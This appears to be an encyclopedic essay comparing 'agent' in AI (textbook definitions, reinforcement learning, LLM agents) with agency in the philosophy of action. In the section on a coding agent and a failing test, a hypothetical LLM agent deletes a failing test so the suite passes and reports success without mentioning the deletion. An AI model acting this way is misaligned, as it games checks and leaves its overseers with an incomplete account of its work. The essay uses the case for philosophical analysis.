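# Agency in Computer Science and in the Philosophy of Action: Where the Two Accounts Part and What Would Join Them

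## What computer scientists and philosophers mean by "agent"

An agent, in the plainest sense, is something that acts, but two fields give the word a technical meaning. In computer science, especially artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that takes in information from its surroundings and responds by doing something to them. Researchers apply the word to robots, chess programs and the language-model systems that now write software for their users. The philosophy of action studies what actions are, how they differ from mere happenings and how to explain them. In that field, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and acting in the full sense means doing something on purpose.

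Both fields count adult human beings as agents, but it is uncertain how far their uses of the word overlap beyond that. A computer scientist can call a program an agent without implying that it acts in the philosophical sense. The term "artificial agent" covers any artificial system that computer science calls an agent, whether or not it acts in that sense.

### The definition in artificial intelligence

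The usual definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and hands, and a robot has cameras and motors. Software receives keystrokes and network packets, and responds by writing files or sending packets.

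What the sensors deliver at one moment is a percept, and the complete history of percepts so far is the percept sequence. The agent's behaviour is then a mathematical function from percept sequences to actions. Russell, Norvig and Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides from the book, write it as

$$f : P^* \to A$$

where $P^*$ is the set of possible percept sequences and $A$ the set of actions. One could in principle write the function out as an enormous table, with a row for every history the agent might meet. The agent program is a separate thing: the code that runs on some physical machine and produces the entries of the table. Two programs with quite different insides can produce the same table.

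Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. Whether this is a good function depends on a performance measure, a rule that scores the sequence of states the environment passes through. For every percept sequence, a rational agent selects the action with the highest expected score, based on that sequence and whatever knowledge the designer built in. Because rationality depends on the expected score and not the actual one, a rational action can still turn out badly, as when a man crosses an empty street and a door falls on him from a passing airliner.

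The simple vacuum cleaner is rational if it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps and clean squares stay clean. If it also loses a point for every movement, it is no longer rational, even though its program is unchanged, because it keeps moving back and forth between two clean squares. Rationality in this sense is a relation between behaviour and a score, which the designer typically chooses.

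The definition rules out very little, as Russell and Norvig acknowledge. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", and they object only that this would not help anyone understand the calculator. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) reports that the same textbook distinguishes agents from mere programs by their autonomous control, persistence over time, adaptation to change and adoption of goals. These traits characterise the agents worth building, but the definition by sensors and actuators requires none of them.

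### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward that it receives over time. In the standard account, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later, the agent receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state, $S_{t+1}$.

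The agent selects actions by a rule called its policy. A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state $s$ and each action $a$, the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that the agent takes $a$ in $s$. Russell and Norvig's agent function takes the whole percept sequence as its input, while a policy takes only the current state. The current state is enough because Sutton and Barto require it to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, a condition called the Markov property.

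The agent's objective is to maximise the total reward over the long run, and not merely the next reward. For tasks with no natural end the plain total could be infinite, so Sutton and Barto use the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts.

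Changing the discount factor $\gamma$ can change which policy is best. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty drink cans, with a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. In a simplified version of their example, the battery is low. Searching now would bring in two cans and then, one step later, a rescue. Recharging now would bring in nothing and then, one step later, two cans. With $\gamma = 0$, searching is better, by 2 to 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, searching yields 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 and recharging yields 1.8, so recharging is better. We might say that the second robot looks ahead, which in the formalism means only that its rewards are summed with a larger $\gamma$.

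In a footnote, Sutton and Barto say they use "agent", "environment" and "action" in place of the engineering terms "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" so that a wider audience will understand. In this literature, then, calling something an agent assigns it a role in the control loop.

### LLM agents

Since the mid-2020s, "agent" has acquired a narrower meaning in the software industry. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, with tools and memory, to carry out a task over many steps.

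In a typical design, an ordinary program gives the model a text containing the user's task and a description of the available tools, such as tools for running commands or editing files. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches some limit. A model can take in only so much text at once, so long tasks also need a memory, such as notes in a file or a summary that replaces the earlier part of the text.

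All this fits the older scheme. The accumulated text serves as the percept sequence, the tool requests are the actions, and the model and the surrounding program together implement the agent function. Developers may use RL to train the model, but the finished agent generally runs on the policy it learned in training, without receiving further reward.

Benthall and Clark, of the company Monitaur, think the industry has diluted the term "agent". In their view, splitting a job into subtasks and sending each to its own "agent" is often just a choice of software architecture, much like breaking a program into subroutines, and creates no difference in motivation or responsibility. They also cite a definition by researchers at OpenAI, on which systems are more or less "agentic" according to how adaptably they achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. This definition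 grades systems but doesn't separate agents from other things. Benthall and Clark also point to the legal sense of the word, in which an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The label "agent" on a commercial LLM product can be read in both the industrial and the legal sense, which is another reason to be careful about what it implies.

### Doing and happening

Philosophers of action start from the contrast between what people do and what merely happens to them. Ferrero (2008), in *Action*, observes that raising one's arm may look exactly like the arm's rising in a spasm. Whatever makes the first an action therefore need not be visible in the movement. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of someone's raising her arm once we take away the arm's upward movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* notes that there are also grades of activity. A fire is active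 when it burns a log, and a cat is active in a further sense when it stalks a bird. A long tradition sets both apart from a person who makes a phone call, and most of the literature concerns this last kind of activity.

The modern debate begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about a good deal, but they shared what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception of action. It explains action in terms of intentional action, which is something done on purpose rather than by accident or as a reflex. On this view, an event counts as an action only if it is an intentional action under some description.

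The usual example used to explain "under some description" is of someone who comes home, flips a switch and turns on the light. She doesn't know that there is a burglar in the house, and the light alerts him. On Anscombe and Davidson's view, she has performed one action with at least three true descriptions: flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar. The action was intentional under the first two descriptions but not under the third, so whether it was intentional depends on which description is meant.

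Alerting the burglar is still an action of hers, though an unintentional one, because the same event was intentional under another description. If her arm had jerked in a seizure and struck the switch, the light would still have come on and the burglar would still have run, but there would be no description under which she moved her arm on purpose, and so no action. Alvin Goldman counts the actions differently. For him, alerting the burglar can be a separate action that flipping the switch generates. On either count, the unintentional action depends on the intentional one.

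The standard conception also ties intentional action closely to acting for a reason. Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for the person's reason. It applies to turning on the light, and she can answer that she did it to see where she was going. It doesn't apply to alerting the burglar, because she had no idea she was doing so.

The standard theory of intentional action, which builds on Davidson's work, holds that behaviour is intentional action when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right mental states are those that make the action reasonable from the agent's own point of view. In the example, they are the woman's desire to light the room and her belief that flipping the switch will do it. Together they justify flipping the switch in her eyes and cause her to flip it. Later versions add intentions, which Michael Bratman and others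 argued are a distinct kind of mental state. The condition "in the right way" excludes deviant causation, in which the right states produce the intended result by the wrong route. Anscombe rejected the standard theory and took the mark of intentional action to be practical knowledge, the knowledge that people have of what they are doing without having to observe themselves.

The standard theory of action implies a theory of agents, on which a being is an agent if its inner organisation is such that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. The theory has persistent critics. Some hold that people can begin an action spontaneously, for no reason, and others that the agent herself, rather than any state or event in her, causes what she does. The standard theory is still the most widely held view in the field, so it is the natural one to compare with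 the definition from AI.

### The thermostat

A household thermostat has a sensor, the thermometer, and an actuator, the switch that controls the heater. Suppose it turns the heater on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and makes no change in between. This rule is a function from percept sequences to actions. It depends on more than the current reading, since at 20 degrees the output depends on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. The thermostat is therefore an agent in the textbook sense. AI researchers readily accept this result, and Russell and colleagues list thermostats alongside humans and robots. The thermostat may even be a rational agent. If the measure is one point for every minute the room spends between 18 and 22 degrees, a device with two actions could do little better.

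David Poole and Alan Mackworth go further in their AI textbook. In the section *Agents Situated in Environments*, they write that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. They also treat whether an agent has purposes as a modelling assumption, even for dogs. A drug-sniffing dog may need a model with goals, while a dog that is only in the background may not. The principle behind this is in their opening section, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, where they judge an agent only by how it acts.

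On the standard theory, by contrast, whether behaviour is an action depends on what caused it. When the temperature falls below 19 degrees, a circuit in the thermostat closes and the heater starts, but the cause is not a desire for warmth together with a belief that the heater will provide it. Nothing makes switching on the heater reasonable from the thermostat's point of view, if it has one. The thermostat therefore does not switch the heater on intentionally under any description, and on the standard conception it performs no action, although the householder who set the dial did.

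Daniel Dennett holds that we can appropriately ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when treating it as rational predicts its behaviour well. He calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. "It wants the room at 20 degrees and thinks the room is too cold" predicts the thermostat's behaviour very well, so a philosopher who agrees with Dennett has less reason to deny that the thermostat is an agent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most defenders of the standard theory are realists about mental states, who hold that the system must really have inner states that represent the world. Even if a realist counts the thermometer's reading as a representation, an agent in Anscombe's and Davidson's sense must also be able to combine what it represents into practical reasoning, from a goal and a view of the means to an action. The thermostat has only one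 reading and two thresholds, and no way to combine them into such reasoning.

The thermostat fails this test but could still be an agent of another kind. Some philosophers recognise a minimal form of agency, the goal-directed regulation of one's interaction with the environment. It requires no beliefs, desires or intentions, and bacteria may have it. One influential account, by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, also requires an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism, which excludes the thermostat.

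### A coding agent and a failing test

The thermostat is an easy case for the standard theory because there is so little inside it, but an LLM agent is harder. Suppose a programmer maintains software that handles dates. It has forty automated tests, each a short piece of code that checks whether the software gives the right output for a given input. One test fails because the software mishandles 29 February. The programmer gives an LLM coding agent access to the project and a single instruction: make the test suite pass.

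The agent runs the tests and gets the failure report. It edits the date-handling code twice, but the test still fails both times. It then writes that the test is out of date, deletes it, and runs the suite again. The remaining thirty-nine tests pass. Finally, it correctly tells the programmer that all tests now pass.

Like the flipping of the switch, the deletion has several true descriptions. It was the removal of a few lines from a file, it made the suite pass, it left the fault in the software, and it took away the one warning the programmer had of that fault. Computer science has no difficulty in calling the system an agent and the deletion an action. For the philosophy of action the case raises a string of questions:

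- What acted? It could be the language model, the model together with the program that runs it in a loop, or some larger system that includes the tools. It could also be that only the programmer acted.
- For what goal? The candidates include a passing test suite, working software, compliance with the instruction, and whatever it was that training rewarded.
- For what reason? The agent generated a sentence about an out-of-date test, and that sentence may or may not have anything to do with why the deletion occurred.
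- With what intention, if any, and under which of the four descriptions?
- With what knowledge of itself? The final message was accurate about the tests and silent about the deletion, and it is unclear whether the system knew, in any sense that a philosopher would accept, what it had done.

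## Why the two literatures have had little contact

The questions about the deleted test are familiar to philosophers of action, who have argued for decades over reasons, intentions and self-knowledge. But philosophers have seldom asked them about computer programs, and the people who build artificial agents have seldom turned to philosophers for answers. Writers in both fields have noticed this and offered several explanations, some much better than others.

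### The evidence that contact has been slight

The fullest complaint comes from Hong Yu Wong, a philosopher at Tübingen. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), he observes that Russell and Norvig's textbook presents the whole of AI as the study of agents without defending the premise that artificial systems are agents. He finds the same assumption in writing on information systems, care robots and language models, where he says researchers give ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but don't ask whether those systems can act. Wong cites five works as examples, but his article proposes a method and does not survey the field.

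Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a neglected question whether AI systems are capable of action. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, writes that the "agents" of computer science and robotics have had little to do with what philosophers mean by the word.

Technical papers make similar admissions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) concedes that agency in AI "differs markedly" from agency in discussions of human behaviour. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers that philosophers mean something rather different by the term. It then gives a definition that matches the opening lines of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency word for word.

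That entry has one paragraph on artificial systems, at the end of a section on other kinds of agency, after mental, epistemic, shared, collective and relational agency. The paragraph cites Dennett and Barandiaran but no AI textbook. Elsewhere the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on robotics in discussing whether skilled activity requires mental representations, but mainly for its bearing on how people drive cars or improvise jazz.

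The claim that the two literatures have had little contact rests on scholars' testimony. Most of the philosophers who testify are introducing their own work on the topic they describe as neglected, which gives them some incentive to find neglect. A count of how often AI textbooks cite philosophers of action, or the reverse, would be stronger evidence. Not everyone sees a gap. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) traces the word "agentic" to the psychologist Albert Bandura, mentions Dennett, and then states that AI had already worked out what makes an artificial system an agent by defining the intelligent agent. A philosopher would object that the definition stipulates an answer, which is roughly Wong's complaint about the textbook.

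### Why philosophers rarely asked what can act

Philosophers of action usually begin with the contrast between doing and happening, which applies to thought as well as to movement. For example, someone may reason her way to a solution, or it may come to her while her mind is wandering. Wong calls explaining such contrasts the problem of action. Solving it for a given piece of behaviour means saying whether the system did it or merely underwent it. He distinguishes this from the problem of agenthood, which is whether the system can act at all. If it can't, none of its behaviour is action, so anyone working on the problem of action has already assumed that the system is an agent.

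The assumption is safe for healthy adult humans, and philosophers went straight to the problem of action. Even critics of the standard theory have mostly argued from adults. One of their counterexamples is a person who scratches out the eyes in a rival's photograph, apparently on purpose but with no further aim. Philosophers also had principled reasons to stay with humans. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, and Wong reports that the prevailing view was once that action requires reason and reason requires language.

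Several reference works support his point about which cases philosophers choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action says it will largely follow tradition in focusing on what humans do intentionally. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this focus back to Aristotle. Lilian O'Brien's handbook chapter *Intentional agency* (2019) says that philosophers study intentional actions more than intentional agency. The agents they consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and philosophers focus on those features.

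The omission matters for software. Anyone can tell the coding agent's deletion of the test in our example from a loss caused by a disk fault. Wong contrasts an output that a system produces through learning with one caused by a glitch in a circuit. He says that being able to tell them apart does not show that the system is active in any substantial sense when there is no glitch. A thermostat may also switch on because the room is cold or because of a short circuit, and on the standard theory it acts in neither case.

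Wong therefore wants the problem of agenthood to come first for AI, but he concedes that solving it requires some conception of what would count as action for the system in question. So in practice researchers would have to work on agenthood and action together, and existing theories of human action would still be useful.

The focus on adults is a good explanation of why philosophers overlooked machines, but I doubt it is complete. By the mid-1990s some philosophers were writing about the minds of simple animals, and in 2009 Tyler Burge argued that even certain single-celled organisms act. Philosophers had reopened the problem of agenthood by then, yet Longin could still call the question about AI neglected in 2020.

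### The difficulty of working down from human action

Elisabeth Pacherie, a philosopher at the CNRS in Paris, writes in the summary of her book *Agency* (2026) that philosophers have taken human intentional action as their paradigm, and that this makes it hard to give positive accounts of more elementary forms of agency.

The word "positive" is important because knowing what something lacks doesn't tell us what it does. If acting means acting on beliefs, desires and reasons, all we can say about a bacterium swimming towards sugar is that it has none of them. That doesn't explain how its swimming differs from drifting in a current. Likewise, a program with no real beliefs could be a thermostat, a chess engine or a coding agent.

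O'Brien's chapter shows how hard it is to fill in the lower part of the scale. She imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly towards nectar despite ample evidence of a barrier, and asks what the bee would need to be an intentional agent. Her answers include the ability to revise its information rationally, desires that lose their force when their object is out of reach, and some independence from the desires its biology gave it.

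She then describes a computer that seems to have all this. It has states that resemble beliefs and desires and guide purposeful behaviour. In a certain informational state, the computer has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on it. Neither the designer nor the surroundings directly determine which it does.

O'Brien still finds it unclear whether the computer itself exercises control. This doubt seems right, since a random element makes the machine's behaviour less predictable without giving the machine control over it. But explaining what the computer lacks raises a dispute about human action. Critics of the standard theory claim that if mental events cause bodily movements, the agent plays no part and nobody does anything. Defenders reply that these events are the agent's own thoughts, and that a richer account of the agent's psychology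 would answer the objection. Because philosophers disagree about how people exercise control, they can hardly apply an agreed test for it to the computer.

Defenders of the standard theory can answer part of Pacherie's point by restricting the theory to intentional agency, as one kind among others. Bacteria are then no counterexample. But the restricted theory does not cover the other kinds, which are the ones she says are hard to describe.

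An alternative account bases agency on how living systems produce and maintain themselves. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2025) compares it with the intention-based account and argues that only the life-based one can establish autonomous agency in systems that contain humans but are not themselves human, such as groups. This supports Pacherie but doesn't help with most software, because Barandiaran's requirement of metabolism excludes current programs along with the thermostat. An LLM agent therefore fits neither account comfortably, since it has no metabolism and whether it has the mental states that the standard theory requires is disputed.

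### "Agent" as a designer's word

Computer scientists left the question alone for a different reason: they wanted a concept that would help them build things. In Russell and Norvig's book, the agent function lets a designer treat a simple reflex program, a planner and a deep learning system as different ways of doing the same job, and a performance measure lets the designer compare them. None of this requires a theory of action, and a program's score doesn't depend on whether its output would count as an action by Davidson's standards.

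In the 1990s, as software agents became fashionable, researchers tried to say which programs counted as agents. In *Intelligent Agents*, a 1995 survey on designing and building such systems, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one.

An agent in the weak sense operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents and possibly people, responds promptly to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. *Intelligent Agents* compares it to a UNIX background process that responds to events. The weak notion assumes little about the mind, but it is stricter than the textbook definition in terms of sensors and actuators. A household thermostat does not qualify because it exchanges no messages with other agents and takes no initiative. In lecture slides, Wooldridge warns that removing any one of the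 properties leaves software you already have. He recommends the weak notion as "a useful computational metaphor and abstraction tool".

The strong notion adds that researchers conceive of the system, or build it, using concepts that we normally apply to people, such as belief and intention. This sounds much closer to philosophy, but conceiving of the system in these terms is enough. A designer who merely finds it convenient to think of a program as having beliefs meets the condition, whatever happens inside the program. A realist about mental states would say that the important question, whether the program actually has beliefs, is still open.

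A year later, in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) proposed a formal definition to distinguish software agents from other programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it will sense later.

The last condition excludes much software. A program that converts colour photographs to black and white fails it, because the program's output has no effect on the next photograph it receives. A thermostat meets it, because the heater changes the temperature that the thermometer will read. But the thermostat meets the whole definition only if a temperature that the householder chose can be the thermostat's own agenda. What makes an agenda a system's own is a hard philosophical question, and Franklin and Graesser did not need to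 settle it to draw up their taxonomy of agents.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), which approaches the subject from law and economics, quotes this definition next to Russell and Norvig's list of the traits that set agents apart from mere programs. Russell and Norvig write that computer agents "are expected to do more", which is worded like a specification. Engineers can use such a list as a set of goals, and a system can meet them to a greater or lesser extent.

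The habit continues with LLM agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* grades what it calls functional agency on three scales, for how a system generates its actions, models their outcomes and adapts. On the outcomes scale, the lowest grade goes to a system that registers only which things go together, a higher one to a system that can predict the effect of an intervention, and the highest to one that can work out what would have happened otherwise. An engineer can use such grades to compare two coding agents, but the programmer in our example could not learn from them whether either agent deletes tests for a reason.

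This cause explains the behaviour of computer scientists better than the other proposed causes do. It fits what they wrote at the time about their aims, and it doesn't require us to assume they were careless. Their definitions of agency were adequate for design, but problems arise when other people take the word to mean more than the designers intended.

### Searle and the debate about understanding

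Wong finds it odd that AI researchers freely attribute agency to their systems but are much more careful about attributing intelligence or understanding. He suggests that this may have to do with the fame of John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back good answers without understanding either. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand a language merely by running the right program.

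Searle's argument may well have made people careful about using the word "understand" but not the word "act". Wong offers this only as a possibility, and there are reasons to doubt that it explains much. Alan Turing had made thinking the central question about machines in 1950, thirty years before Searle's argument. The argument also extends easily to action. On the standard theory, agents act for reasons, and if having reasons requires understanding, a system without understanding cannot act. Wong says that the issues of agency and intelligence are not so very different. Searle was also a theorist of action, and Wong lists him among those who explain action by intentions. His argument could just as well have brought the two fields together, so its fame alone doesn't explain why they had little contact.

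### The turn to responsibility

When philosophers did write about artificial agents, they were often addressing a moral question. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that artificial systems can be moral agents, and they needed a definition of an agent to make this argument. According to van Lier, their definition covers any system that initiates a change in its environment, and they accept that it does not distinguish a man called Jan from an earthquake.

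Van Lier objects that "agent" on this broad definition means little more than "cause", and that any interesting distinction has to come from an adjective, as in "rational agent" or "moral agent". She prefers a narrower sense, in which an agent is something that things can be up to. Her test case is the self-driving laboratory, where an AI system designs experiments and a robot performs them, sometimes for days without human help. One could call this autonomy, but one could also call it higher-level automation, since the equipment limits what the system can try and the method for designing the experiments is often predetermined. Van Lier doesn't decide between the two descriptions, but the issue would not arise on the broad definition.

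A related worry is the "responsibility gap", the possibility that a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to be responsible. Sven Nyholm responds by treating an automated car or weapon as a junior partner in a collaboration, under human supervision. This may help in assigning blame, but it assumes that the machine contributes some agency of its own.

Two papers move from questions about action to questions about responsibility. Onyeukaziri (2023), in *Action and Agency in Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether "action" means the same when applied to an intelligent system as when applied to a person. He then argues that AI systems cannot have free agency, so they cannot be morally responsible, and that governments should determine who is. Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, works through standard problems in action theory and concludes that agency is not a fact to be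 discovered. In his view, when we ask about agency we want to know whether the agent is responsible for its actions.

There are good reasons to keep the two questions apart, though Tollon's proposal would merge them. Young children, cats and people acting under duress all do things on purpose, yet we excuse many of them from responsibility. So even if a coding agent is not responsible for the deletion, the deletion may still have been an action. The interest in responsibility may have prolonged the separation between the two literatures, but it didn't begin it, because Floridi and Sanders published in 2004, well after the textbooks and definitions of the 1990s had fixed how computer scientists talk about agents.

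### The exceptions

The two literatures have also had real contact, most extensively in the BDI tradition, in which computer scientists turned Bratman's theory of planning into logics and software. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) claims more broadly that philosophical conceptions of agency influenced the one in computer science, and through it the development of modern AI. Among philosophers, Dennett long discussed machines and people in the same terms.

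Other exceptions are recent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) cites Anscombe, Davidson, Goldman, Frankfurt, Bratman and Velleman within a few sentences to suggest that AI agents lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency, because we do not know them to have mental states. The paper draws on the right literature, but its argument is too quick. Not knowing that a system has mental states does not show that it has none, and the argument does not consider forms of agency that might not require them.

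The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Leonard Dung each published an article in 2024 on whether and how artificial systems can be agents, and Wong cites both as signs of a new literature. Van Lier recommends connecting the two literatures in her second paper of 2023, *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*. She argues that scientists who call their AI systems agents should keep the word, partly because it gives them access to philosophers' work on agency. She would use the objections to the word as standards that any account of artificial agency has to meet.

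These cases show that the two fields did not ignore each other. They are weaker evidence against the claim that, at least before about 2020, few people asked whether artificial systems act. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque drew on Bratman for one of the best-known logics of intention, yet Wong lists them among the writers who simply assume that artificial systems are agents. They could build on Bratman's account of what intentions do without asking whether a program that follows their logic intends anything.

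## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

Anyone who asks whether a program acts has to say which thing they mean. This is rarely a problem with people, because everyone can point to a person's body. A robot has a body too, but the engineers who write its software often draw the agent's boundary somewhere inside that body. An LLM agent has no body. Reinforcement learning gives designers a rule for separating the agent from its environment, while philosophers of action ask which movements belong to the individual as a whole.

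### The boundary in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the agent, which according to Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. Suppose a learning program controls a robot arm. The program can send a motor any voltage in the permitted range, but how the arm then moves depends on friction, wear and the weight in the gripper. The motors, joints and sensors therefore usually belong to the environment. When the same framework describes a person, the muscles, skeleton and sense organs also belong to the environment.

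The reward also belongs to the environment, even if a circuit inside a robot computes it. The reward defines the task, so an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. The agent may still know exactly how its reward depends on its actions, because the boundary marks the limit of its control, not its knowledge. Similarly, someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and still be unable to solve it.

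This rule determines what lies outside the agent, but it doesn't require everything the agent can change to lie inside. Sutton and Barto therefore let the boundary vary with the designer's purpose. Their can-collecting robot has separate components for navigating, interpreting its sensors and moving its gripper. The learning agent only decides, from the battery level, whether to search for cans, wait or recharge. The navigation software is therefore part of this agent's environment, as is the corridor.

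Suppose an engineer wants the robot to pick up cans faster and more smoothly. She could define another learning agent, whose actions are the voltages sent to the gripper's motors and whose states include the angles of its joints. The original agent's decision to search, which is one of its actions, becomes part of the new agent's state. The robot then contains two agents, and neither agent's boundary with its environment matches the robot's casing.

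Sutton and Barto point out in an exercise that a driver's actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, twitches of the muscles, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these definitions. Their position is that, in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards settles the boundary between agent and environment. Poole and Mackworth draw the boundary differently in *Agents and Environments*, a section of their textbook, where an agent consists of a body and a controller. A robot's arm is therefore part of the agent in their account, and no experiment could show which book is right about this.

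Where we draw the boundary can still affect the mathematics. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers can often formulate the same RL problem in several ways, for instance by moving a pre-processing step across the boundary. If a neural network turns camera images into actions, the agent could be all of its layers or only the last few, with the earlier layers serving as a sensor. If the earlier layers discard colour, the smaller agent's policy cannot depend on colour, and its best policy may differ from the best policy for the whole network. The boundary might also shift over time. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control of its surroundings.

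### Guidance by the whole individual

Philosophers of action find it odd to count a person's muscles as part of her environment. Raising her arm is something she does, while the signals in her motor nerves are events inside her that she may know nothing about. Philosophers therefore tend to look for what makes a movement something the whole individual does. The dissertation *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* asks how the standard theory can explain this, since a mental state is only a part of the agent.

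Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He held that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it happens, whatever caused it beforehand. As Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, behaviour is purposive on this account when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and these adjustments have a separate explanation from the interference. A hand that tightens its grip on a slipping cup is purposive, but a river that flows round a boulder probably is not, because the same physical forces can explain both the obstruction and the detour.

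Behaviour can be purposive without being action. Carter gives Frankfurt's example of pupils, which dilate when the light fades. The dilation is purposive because it compensates for the darkness, but the person does not dilate her pupils. A mechanism in her guides the movement, and we cannot identify that mechanism with her.

Guidance does not require constant intervention. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill at a speed and in a direction that suit him. He touches nothing, yet the car moves under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. As Di Nucci explains, if guiding were itself something the agent had to do, Frankfurt's account would explain action by appealing to another action.

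Frankfurt thought that spiders, like people, guide some of their movements and not others. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* describes a jumping spider that guides its legs as it walks towards its prey, but not when they contract at the touch of a toxic substance. Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes, *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, reconstruct the argument against the standard theory. On this reconstruction, spiders have no intentions, so intentions cannot explain the contrast between their guided and unguided movements. Since the contrast is the same in people, intentions cannot explain it in people either.

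A defender of the standard theory can deny that the contrast is the same, and say that human action merely resembles what spiders do. They can also accept guidance and keep the mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kieran Setiya's version, in which a desire both causes the behaviour and continues to guide it. So guidance alone does not decide between the standard theory and its critics. Later attempts to build a full theory on guidance have also drawn criticism, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) recommends following Anscombe instead.

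Frankfurt distinguishes mechanisms that we can identify with the agent from those we cannot, but his definition of purposive behaviour gives no way to tell them apart. This gap matters a good deal for machines. Tyler Burge's account of primitive agency, which Wong quotes, offers a criterion. Primitive agency is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism". The behaviour must come from the individual's central capacities, which coordinate its sub-systems, and not purely from the sub-systems. Physiologists draw a similar distinction between actions, which the central nervous system controls, and reflexes, which peripheral mechanisms control.

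Burge applies the criterion to certain single-celled organisms, so it requires neither reasoning nor language. But "central" is hard to define for a cell, which has no nervous system. Treating the nucleus as the center would exclude bacteria, which have no nucleus.

Buehler's proposal for primates is more definite. A macaque searching a bush for raspberries guides its attention from place to place, until a bright object at the edge of its view captures its attention. Buehler argues that the difference between guiding attention and having it captured lies in the central executive system, which psychologists identify by functions such as switching between tasks, keeping relevant information in memory and suppressing distractions. In his view, an animal doesn't guide a movement just because a representation of a goal causes it. The motor system represents how far to bend each finger, but these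 representations belong to that system and not to the animal. He conjectures that in other creatures too some central structure coordinates the sub-systems, and that it need not be psychological. If he is right, biologists could discover what an animal's guidance consists in, whereas an RL designer can choose where to put the boundary.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take the designer's freedom much further. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what to count. They start from four properties, largely taken from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency: an agent is an individual with a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that deciding whether a system has any one of these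 properties requires a prior choice.

On individuality, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what the person acts and perceives with, or an object in the surroundings. They combine this example with Jiang's work to argue that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that important quantities, such as the optimal policy, can depend on which one is chosen.

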